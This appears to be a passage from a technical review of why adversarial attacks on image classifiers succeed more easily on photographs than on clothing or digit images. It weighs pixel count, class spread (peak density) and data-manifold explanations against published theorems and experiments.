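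ImageNet also has many more classes. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten, so an attacker has nine wrong labels to aim for, while ImageNet has 999, many of them similar to the right one. Sutton and colleagues counted a change from one breed of dog to another as an error like any other. Attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks needed much smaller changes for cats against dogs than for frogs against ships, so some of ImageNet's vulnerability may come from its fine-grained labels rather than its images. Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, also suggest this. The entries that RobustBench ranks 21st to 25th on that dataset have robust accuracies of only 30% to 31%, and clean accuracies of 64% to 66%.

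A cleaner measurement would run the same minimum-distortion attack on networks of the same design for all three datasets and report the median distortion. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduces one suitable attack. It searches for the most confidently misclassified image within a distortion budget and keeps adjusting that budget to bring the image closer to the decision boundary. The attack works for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, needs few steps and little tuning, and would avoid the problem of unequal budgets.

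## The view that more pixels make attacks easier

A 224×224 colour photograph has 192 times as many values for an attacker to change as a Fashion-MNIST picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that high input dimension is enough to make even a simple classifier vulnerable, because many changes too small to see can add up to one large change in the output. If so, the difference in vulnerability between Fashion-MNIST and photographs could come from image size, regardless of what the pictures show.

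### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of the score w·x + b. A change δ to the image shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack is FGSM, which here follows the signs of the weights. The contributions then all point the same way, and the score shifts by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 size of w, is the sum of the weights ignoring signs. If the average weight has size m, this equals εmn. The budget per pixel stays fixed as the image grows, but the shift does not.

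The table shows this for equal weights with an ℓ2 length of 1, so each weight is 1/√n and they sum to √n. The last column gives the typical shift when the signs of the changes are random.

| Pixel values (n) | Each weight | Sum of weights | Shift from an attack of 8/255 | Shift from random changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 55 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
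| 150,528 | 0.0026 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

The label of an image with a score of 2 would change only at the largest of the three sizes. Random changes mostly cancel out at every size, which fits Sutton and colleagues' finding that ImageNet networks tolerate random noise far larger than the attacks that fool them.

Equal weights are the extreme case. A classifier that put all its weight on one pixel would have ‖w‖₁ = 1 at any image size, so the argument applies only to classifiers that spread their weight widely. It also assumes a limit on the change to each pixel value. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget can shift the score by up to that budget times the ℓ2 length of w, whatever n is.

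Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixels by up to 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a neural network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 in every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, barely better than the undefended network's 89.4%. The attack therefore works because its changes line up with the weights, and training on random noise of the same size per pixel protects a network little against it.

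### Why the architecture drops out

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to deep networks and corrected it. Goodfellow's shift of εmn grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. In practice, units with more inputs start with smaller weights, so the shift grows in proportion to √n instead.

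The derivation approximates the rise in loss from a small input change δ as ∇L·δ. An ℓ∞ attack that can change each pixel by up to ε can therefore raise the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁. The effect of adding pixels then depends on how the ℓ1 norm of the gradient changes with the number of pixels.

A unit connected to all n pixels usually starts with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/n, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√n, so the absolute values of all n weights sum to about √n.

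In a deep network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and output zero otherwise, a pixel influences an output score along many paths. The gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is a sum over these paths. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any of its units is switched off. Squaring this sum and averaging over the random weights removes the cross-terms between different paths, because the weights average zero and are uncorrelated. Each path then contributes a product with one factor per unit. A unit with k inputs has weights of variance 2/k and is switched on half the time, so its factor is 2/k × 1/2 = 1/k.

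A random walk gives the sum of the paths' contributions to the squared gradient. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one of each unit's k inputs with equal probability. The probability of following a given path is the product of the factors 1/k along it, which is exactly that path's contribution. Every walk ends at a pixel, so the contributions of all paths sum to 1. The gradient of the score therefore has an ℓ2 length of about 1, regardless of the network's depth or width.

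If all pixels are connected in the same way, each gets an equal share, 1/n, of the gradient's squared length. A typical entry of the gradient is then 1/√n, and the ℓ1 size is n × 1/√n = √n. In a network with one hidden layer of h units, each pixel has h paths to the output. Each path contributes 1/n × 1/h, so h cancels and the total is 1/n. The gradient of the loss is a mixture of the gradients of the class scores, so it scales the same way.

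The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- No path passes through a layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/k.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and those entering the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which convolutional networks satisfy except near the edges of the image.

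Many standard networks approximately meet these conditions before training. The conditions do not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose shortcuts carry signals past a layer unchanged. They also exclude average pooling, in which a unit outputs the mean of *a* inputs. The weights are fixed at 1/*a*, well below the random size of about 1/√*a*, so they shrink the gradient. According to another theorem in the paper, the √n growth would disappear in a network that reduced the image to one value per channel by average pooling alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each type and found that those with average pooling were more robust at almost the same accuracy. The gain was smaller than predicted because training had made their gradients about ten times as large as the theorem allowed for.

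### What happens after training

The theorems describe networks with random weights, which are not useful as classifiers. To test whether √n growth also occurs in trained networks, the same team enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size, stretching the filters to cover the same part of the picture. The input dimension rose from 3,072 to 196,608, so √n rose eightfold.

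After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew linearly with √n. The share of images whose predicted label an attack could change with a budget of 0.0008, a fifth of an 8-bit step, also grew. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes. The team repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, this time shrinking 256×256 originals, and found essentially the same dependence.

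Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared training images with test images to explain why training does not remove the effect. On the training images, after about 50 passes through the data, the gradients shrank steadily and stopped depending on image size. On the test images, the gradients kept growing in proportion to √n. They suggest that away from the images a network has seen, its gradients move back towards what they were before training. Stopping training early, when the loss on test images was lowest, made the networks less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

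Adversarial training made vulnerability depend less on image size and, when it was strong enough, nearly removed the dependence. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this took a perturbation budget of about 0.0001 in training, roughly where clean accuracy began to fall. The networks then behaved as if they had first shrunk the pictures back to 32×32. On the real high-resolution photographs, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies, so more pixels can help a network whose training controls its gradients.

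All of this assumes that the network is roughly linear near each image, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces. If Goodfellow's account were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. In the networks tested, the path between them crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did.

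That rules out the literal version, but the slope can stay nearly the same even when a path crosses many pieces. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average size of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever of several training methods they used. At least on the largest enlarged pictures, gradients near an image averaged about twice the size of those at the image itself, so the linear estimate there is too low, but by a modest factor.

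### Errors on a sphere

A separate argument for the importance of dimension makes no assumption about weights. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced images with points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. They proved that for any classifier with accuracy p of at least one half on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most of order

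Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33.

The proof uses an older theorem in geometry, which shows that a given share of errors is as far as possible from everything else when the errors form a single round cap at one pole. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie near the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere therefore has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√n, which is 0.083 at n = 784, so even this arrangement leaves the average point only a short way from the cap's edge.

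The table uses the same formula to estimate the largest possible average distance. Its dimensions come from the image datasets, but the estimates apply to the sphere.

| Error rate | n = 784 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.0060 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.0080 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.186 | 0.094 | 0.0134 |

Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 slightly more than doubles the distance, while going from 784 dimensions to 150,528 divides it by 14. On a sphere of radius 1, the coordinates shrink as n grows, but the pixel values of an image do not. If the sphere is enlarged to keep the coordinates the same size, the distance in the first row becomes 2.33 for every n. The ℓ2 size of the smallest attack then stays constant while the change per coordinate falls as 1/√n, the same scaling that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived from the weights.

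Trained networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million test points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. Sixty more networks of three designs, one of them with 29 million weights, all had average distances to an error near the largest possible for their error rates. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proves similar limits for a wider family of distributions that includes the spheres.

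The theorem links vulnerability to errors, so it does not imply that a classifier with no errors is vulnerable, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. A simple network that squares its hidden values learned to separate the two spheres perfectly with unlimited training data, but with a million examples it still had adversarial examples, even though random testing found no mistakes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the same problem from a graph of which points lie near each other.

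Robustness has much more room to improve on real images than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The network's errors were five times closer than its error rate required, so the geometry that limits robustness on the sphere does not explain most of the vulnerability on digits.

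### When the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised the most direct objection to the linear argument. An attack's effect on the score w·x grows with the number of pixels, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score grows too, and the ratio between the two stays constant.

Suppose two classes differ on average by s in every pixel, and the classifier's weights have magnitude 1/√n and signs that match the difference. The classes' average scores are n × s/√n = s√n apart. An attack that changes each pixel by ε shifts a score by ε√n, so it moves an average image's score to the midpoint between the classes when ε = s/2. If s = 0.1, the attacker needs a change of 0.05 per pixel whether the image has 784 values or 150,528. The attack in the earlier table became more powerful in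 larger images only because the score stayed at 2.

When the weights are random, their signs have nothing to do with the image, so the image's contributions to the score mostly cancel, while those from the attacker's changes all add up. The √n growth therefore holds for an untrained network. For a trained one, it depends on how closely training has matched the weights to differences that really separate the classes.

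To test their objection, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once at 28×28 pixels and once on digits enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation, with a little noise added to both. Both classifiers got 2.7% of digits wrong. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel. The large images had 51 times as many pixels, but the attacker still had to change each pixel by almost the same amount. Under the √n rule, the change per pixel would have fallen to a seventh.

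They also built a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100×100-pixel image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to cross the classifier's boundary, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

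In other linear problems, adding inputs can make attacks more damaging, as Ribeiro and Schön (2022) demonstrated in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. In their example, each of m inputs depends weakly on a target number with variance 1, and the best predictor gives every input a weight of 1/√m. Its mean squared error is 1/m, so it becomes more accurate as inputs are added. But the weights sum to √m, and by the paper's formula an attack of 8/255 on every input raises the error to at least 0.77 with 784 inputs and at least 148 with 150,528.

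This happens because of how the inputs are scaled. Ribeiro and Schön keep the total ℓ2 length of the inputs constant, so each input gets smaller as m grows, but the attacker's budget for it does not. If each input kept its size, the same predictions would need weights of 1/m, which sum to 1 for any m, and the growth would vanish. Photographs are closer to this second case, since pixel values don't get smaller when a camera records more pixels. One example in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that more inputs can even make a linear model safer.

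Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments partly answer the objection. They counted changed labels as well as measuring gradients, and a label changes only if the attack's effect exceeds the margin. In their ordinarily trained networks, the effect outgrew the margin as pictures were enlarged, even though the enlargement method was almost as simple as the one Tanay and Griffin used on digits. Tanay and Griffin's regularised support vector machines (penalised for large weights) showed no such effect, and neither did deep networks after strong adversarial training. Extra pixels seem to do harm when training lets the network respond to them in ways that do not help it classify.

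### How much of the gap pixel count could explain

Even if the √n rule held exactly and margins did not grow, it would explain only part of the difference between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many values, so the rule predicts that an attack needs half as large a change per pixel value and a change of the same ℓ2 size. The measured changes were smaller on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 3.8 to 7.4 per pixel value and 1.9 to 3.8 in ℓ2 size, depending on the CIFAR-10 network, which leaves a factor of about two to four unexplained. The rule falls further short for the house numbers. It predicts half the ℓ∞ budget needed on Fashion-MNIST, but attacks on the same network design needed only a tenth.

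The rule should explain even less for adversarially trained networks. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training nearly removed the effect of image size at a budget about 300 times smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. If that result carries over from enlarged pictures to different datasets, pixel count should hardly matter for these networks. Yet the clothing images still needed six times as much change per pixel value.

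The rule errs in the other direction between MNIST and ImageNet. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, used an older minimum-distortion attack and found an average change per pixel value of 0.089 for a small network on MNIST and 0.0107 for VGG16 on ImageNet. This is an eightfold drop, but the rule predicts a sixteenfold one, based on Bell's count of 196,608 values per ImageNet picture. The networks and the pictures differ so much that this is only a rough check.

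*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also finds that attacks get easier as resolution rises, but leaves open whether the networks or the geometry of the data are responsible. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports distances to the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 images, which depended much more on the training method than on the architecture. The weak effect of architecture fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, but the distances can vary widely with training even when the number of pixels stays the same.

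*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, based on the dimensions inside the network rather than the number of pixels. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition, and the paper argues that attacks exploit this overlap. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used, and the predicted signs of interference became stronger even though the number of pixels stayed the same.

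## The view that the spread of the images matters, not the pixel count

Pixel count explains only part of the gap between clothing images and photographs under the √n rule, and strong adversarial training nearly removed its effect in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that if the images of a class spread widely through pixel space, every possible classifier has adversarial examples for that class. They also argued that photographs are harder to defend than digits because photographs spread more widely. On this view, CIFAR-10 would be more vulnerable than Fashion-MNIST even if the two had the same number of pixels.

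### Half a sphere and its surroundings

The theorem relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, extending the southern half northwards by 0.1, about six degrees of latitude, increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 784 dimensions, a half extended by the same distance covers at least 98.7% of the sphere, and in 3,072 dimensions it misses about one point in seven million. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator.

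In n dimensions, the share of the sphere within a distance ε of a half sphere is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

According to the isoperimetric inequality, the older theorem behind Gilmer and colleagues' bound, no set covering half the sphere gains less area than a hemisphere when extended outward by a fixed distance. Thousands of scattered patches with the same total area would gain more, because their combined boundary is longer.

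Suppose the points on the sphere are images, and a classifier labels at most half of them "sneaker". The other labels cover at least half the sphere, so extending their region by ε takes in almost everything. Almost every image labeled "sneaker" is therefore within ε of an image with a different label. This is true wherever the classifier draws the boundary, because the inequality holds for regions of any shape.

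Unlike that bound, Shafahi and colleagues' result applies even to a classifier that labels every original image correctly, because they count any change away from the correct label as an adversarial example.

### The theorem for images

An image with n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A probability density describes how the images of a class are distributed over the cube. Its highest value, the peak density U, measures how tightly the class is packed where it is densest. The cube has a volume of 1, so the average density is 1 and U is at least 1. A class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube would have a U of 10, and one spread evenly over a millionth would have a U of a million.

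The theorem applies to any classifier that gives every point of the cube a label, and to any class c whose label covers at most half the cube. (At most one class can cover more than half.) Draw a random image of class c. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report a typo in the original statement and take this formula from the proof. The original leaves out the ε in the denominator, and a line in its appendix has −2πε² in the exponent where the derivation gives −πε².

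For U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π) is 0.0432, and dividing by 2π gives 0.0069. At least 99.3% of the images are therefore either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of an image that is. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by 9/255 on an image of Fashion-MNIST's size and by less than 1/255 on a 224×224 colour photograph. For comparison, two images of random static are typically about 11 apart at the smaller size and 158 at the larger.

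A U of 1 describes only random static, in which every pixel value is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. No classifier could tell two such classes apart. A classifier could in principle perfectly separate ten classes that divided the cube equally. Each of those classes would have a U of 10, and the guarantee at ε = 1 would still be 93.1%.

### The proof

Shafahi and colleagues started from the normal distribution, whose worst case is known, and carried the result over to the cube. They could not reuse the argument for the sphere because no single shape in a cube always gains the least volume when extended.

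Suppose a random point has n independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among all sets that contain this point with probability one half, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least probability when extended by a distance t. Its probability rises to Φ(t), the probability that a single such variable is below t. Any set with probability at least one half therefore reaches at least Φ(t) when extended by t.

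Replacing each coordinate z of the normal point with Φ(z), which is between 0 and 1, turns the point into an image. The image is uniformly distributed over the cube, since Φ(z) is below 0.3 with probability 0.3, and the same holds for every other value between 0 and 1. The probability of a set of normal points is therefore the volume of the corresponding set of images. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so the replacement shrinks every distance to at most about 0.4 times its original length. Normal points within √(2π)·ε of a set therefore become images within ε of the corresponding set. So any set that fills at least half the cube fills at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of it when extended by ε.

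Apply this to all the images that the classifier does not label c, which fill at least half the cube. The images that remain outside the extended set are safe: they have the label c, and so does everything within ε of them. Their volume is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). A standard estimate for the tail of the normal distribution,

1 − Φ(t) < exp(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

with t = √(2π)·ε, makes this volume less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

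The proof uses the data distribution only in its last step. Images of class c may be concentrated in the safe region, but their density never exceeds U, so the probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most U times the region's volume. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives the theorem.

The number of pixels has dropped out, but it returns when the budget is a change per pixel value. For a mean squared error of γ, ε² equals nγ, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the guarantee as

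1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

If U stays at 1, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value guarantees errors for 98.4% of images with 784 pixel values and 99.9993% of images with 3,072. But if U grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, it can cancel the effect of having more of them. Whether more pixels make a class harder to defend therefore depends on how U changes with the number of pixels.

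### How a larger U weakens the guarantee

The table gives the ℓ2 change at which the theorem guarantees errors for 99% of a class.

| Peak density U | ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 1 million | 2.24 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.57 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 27.1 |

The required change grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of U, but U can be enormous. For example, if each pixel in a class of 28×28 images varies evenly and independently over half of its range, the images fill a cube with sides of 0.5, and U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem then guarantees errors for 99% of the class only at an ℓ2 change of 13, or 0.47 per pixel value. A change that large could turn one picture into another. The last row of the table is close to the largest change possible at this image size, since opposite corners of the full cube of possible images are 28 apart.

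The next table gives the largest U for which the guarantee is above zero when the budget equals a change of 8/255 in every pixel. The last column converts that U into the share of its range each pixel would have to cover if pixels varied evenly and independently.

| Image size | ℓ2 size of the change | Largest U | Share of each pixel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 | 62 | 99.5% |
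| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 146,000 | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 crop | 12.2 | 10²⁰⁴ | 99.7% |

The last column barely changes with image size, although the limit on U is far higher for large photographs. At this budget, the theorem guarantees nothing at any of the three sizes unless a class is almost as spread out as random static.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker result under a milder condition. At least one image in a class has an adversarial example within ε if the class occupies a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²), which is 2.2% of the cube for ε = 1. Their example, in which a cube with sides of 0.043 is big enough for large n, sets ε to √n, the distance between opposite corners of the full cube. An attacker with that budget can replace any image with any other, so the guarantee is trivial in that case.

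The theorem is weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. The formula is the same, but ε can't usefully exceed 1 because an ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other. A tighter version helps when the classifier assigns a class only a small share of the cube, as it must for at least one class if there are 1,000. If that class evenly filled a thousandth of the cube, an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 could change the classification of at least 58% of its images. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets grow almost as slowly in ℓ∞ as their formula allows, so a better proof would not strengthen the bound much.

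For attacks that may change at most k of an image's n pixel values by any amount, they proved a guarantee of 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, changing 65 of 784 values (8.3%) would be enough for 99% of the images, as would changing 894 of 150,528 (0.6%), again provided that U does not rise with image size.

### Why peak density might measure complexity

Shafahi and colleagues interpret the U of a class as an inverse measure of how complex its images are. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit usually match, because the background is black and the strokes are several pixels wide. The images of a digit are therefore packed into a small part of the cube, which makes U large. Photographs have textures and varied backgrounds, so their neighbouring pixels are less correlated and the images within a class differ more. This should give photographs a lower U and make them more vulnerable.

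By the same reasoning, Fashion-MNIST should fall between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in vulnerability. Its fabrics come in many shades of grey, but every item sits on a black background in much the same position. Chowdhury's one-step attacks gave the same order, although they were weak evidence.

Peak density is an imperfect measure of complexity, partly because it depends on the most crowded spot in the class. Adding a few near-identical pictures to a widely spread class can make U huge and eliminate the guarantee, although almost all of the original images are as close to an error as before. A single pixel that is exactly black in every image of a class makes U infinite, because the images then lie on one face of the cube, which has no volume.

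Shafahi and colleagues suggest avoiding infinite values by adding a little random noise to every pixel, applying the theorem to the noisy images, and counting the noise as part of the attack. They say noise of up to 0.022 in either direction is enough for a meaningful bound. But that noise produces the small cube with sides of 0.043 again, and the guarantee for that cube applies only when the attacker can replace the whole picture.

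The researchers had no direct estimate of U for photographs, and inferred from how easily attacks succeeded that it was lower. In a short web version of the paper, the University of Maryland's *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), they claim only that complex classes "may have much lower values" of U.

### Copying pixels sets no new limit

To separate image size from content, Shafahi and colleagues replaced every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b×b block of identical pixels. They proved that the enlarged digits are no harder to defend, so a high input dimension is not enough to make robust classification impossible.

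Suppose that every possible classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of some class. Then every possible classifier of the enlarged digits has adversarial examples within bε for at least the same share. The converse is also true.

Both halves of the proof build one classifier out of another. The first half starts with any classifier of enlarged digits and adds a step in front of it that enlarges small ones. The combination classifies small digits, so by assumption a change of at most ε fools it on a share p of them. The enlarging step copies each entry of that change b² times, which multiplies its ℓ2 size by b. A change of at most bε therefore fools the classifier of enlarged digits on the same share of images.

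For the converse, any classifier of small digits can also classify enlarged digits if each block is first averaged into one pixel. By assumption, a change of at most bε fools this combined classifier. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 size of any change by at least a factor of b, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. A change of at most ε therefore fools the classifier of small digits.

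The best achievable robustness therefore grows by a factor of b in ℓ2 and stays the same per pixel value. Tanay and Griffin had measured nearly the same effect with their linear classifiers on enlarged digits, but this proof covers every classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the result to U growing just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. This can't be literally true, because images in which four neighbouring pixels always match have no volume, so their U is infinite. The proof is unaffected because it uses neither U nor concentration of measure.

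The averaging argument also applies to real photographs, whose extra pixels contain new detail. If some classifier withstands changes of up to ε on 112×112 photographs, a classifier that first averages 224×224 versions down to that size withstands changes of up to 2ε. Higher resolution therefore can't reduce the best possible classifier's robustness per pixel value, though it can still make the classifier that training finds less robust.

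### Digits at three sizes

To see how resolution affects vulnerability in practice, Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at 28×28, 56×56 and 112×112 pixels, with and without adversarial training. The networks had the same number of convolutional layers and filters, and only the fully connected layer changed to fit the larger images. They attacked the networks with 100-step PGD and plotted vulnerability against the ℓ2 budget.

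With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were far more vulnerable. The best possible classifier tolerates twice as large an ℓ2 change on 56×56 digits as on 28×28 digits, but the network trained on 56×56 digits tolerated a smaller change than the one trained on 28×28 digits. This is worse than Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √n rule, under which the tolerated ℓ2 change stays constant as images grow. Fixed-size filters may have contributed, because they cover a smaller part of an enlarged digit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had stretched their filters to avoid this.

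Adversarial training reversed the result. Each doubling of the image's width, from 28×28 to 56×56 to 112×112, doubled the ℓ2 change that the network could tolerate, as the theorem on copied pixels predicts for the best possible classifiers. Per pixel value, the three networks were about equally robust, although the input dimension grew sixteenfold, from 784 to 12,544. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the extra vulnerability after ordinary training came from the training and not from a limit in the data.

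They also suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the best possible robustness. They cite the doubling and a sudden drop from high robustness to high vulnerability once ε passed a threshold, a drop that resembles the theorem's exponential term. Neither observation establishes how close the networks were to the limit. Networks that had learned to average the copied pixels would show the same doubling even if all three were well below it. A sudden drop can also occur because adversarial training prepares a network for one budget and not for larger ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive because the setting is so simple.

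### Enlarged digits against photographs

The second experiment compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. The digits have 3,136 pixel values and the photographs 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD. These networks were far more vulnerable than the digit networks, both with and without adversarial training. They conclude that adversarial training works better on some datasets than on others largely because of differences in complexity, not dimension.

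The image sizes differ by only about 2%, so the result hardly depends on whether the budget is in ℓ2 or per pixel value. The unequal number of attack steps cannot explain the result either, since the photographs were more vulnerable despite being attacked for fewer steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that datasets can differ greatly in vulnerability without differing in pixel count.

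It is much weaker evidence that U is the cause. The photographs also have colour, less uniform backgrounds and objects seen from more angles, any of which could affect vulnerability other than through peak density. The distance between classes, which U does not capture, could matter too. The peak density of the cat photographs is the same whether the classifier is telling cats from dogs or from ships, yet Sutton and colleagues found the cat-dog task much easier to attack than the frog-ship task.

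The comparison also used MNIST, not Fashion-MNIST. MNIST is the dataset most likely to show a gap with photographs, because its images are close to black and white and its classes are easy to tell apart. Clothing images of the same size would probably have been more vulnerable than the digits, so the result does not measure the gap between clothing and photographs.

### Classes that are not spread out

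The theorem limits every classifier, but only for classes that spread through a large part of the cube. For a tightly packed class, the guarantee drops below zero, which leaves open whether a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measurements suggest that real image classes are packed tightly enough for this to happen.

Human vision also supports this view. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the ℓ2 budget of 12.2 in the earlier table is enough to turn a 7×7 patch from black to white or to change every pixel value by 8/255. People can usually still name the object after either change. If they could name it after every change within that budget, their judgement would be a robust classifier and, by the theorem, the peak density of the photographs would have to be at least about 10²⁰⁴.

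Shafahi and colleagues considered other ways to avoid the limit. A classifier could label most of the cube "don't know" and leave only small regions for the real classes, but an attacker could then push images into the "don't know" region. Recording images at a lower resolution might help if it did not raise U much, but shrinking them after the attacker has changed them would not remove the limit that applies at the original size. Adversarial examples could also exist but be too hard to compute, which would protect a classifier in practice.

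Conversely, the later paper *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised, with almost all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This is because a safe image needs a margin of ε around it, and in high dimensions even a thin margin takes up nearly all the volume. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

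Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because localised classes can lie close together. If two classes each lay on a thin sheet with almost no volume, and the sheets ran side by side a tiny distance apart, a tiny change would move an image from one class to the other.

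## The view that unused directions in pixel space are to blame

If a dataset's images lie on a thin sheet in pixel space, training doesn't determine how a classifier responds to changes that move an image off the sheet. The classifier can label every training and test image correctly while its output changes steeply in every direction off the sheet, which an attacker can exploit. On this view, photographs are easier to attack than clothing images because their pixel space has more unused directions.

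Researchers call the sheet of plausible pictures in pixel space the data manifold. An on-manifold attack turns one plausible picture into another, for example by raising the top of a sneaker until it resembles an ankle boot, and may also mislead a person. An off-manifold attack adds a pattern that no picture in the dataset contains. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) identifies the gap between the dimension of pixel space and that of the manifold as the root cause of off-manifold attacks.

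### Counting the directions that images use

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension come from the distances between neighbouring images. Suppose that images evenly fill a d-dimensional sheet around one image, whose nearest neighbour is at distance r₁ and whose second-nearest is at r₂. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with 1/t of that radius has t⁻ᵈ of the volume, so

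probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than t = t⁻ᵈ

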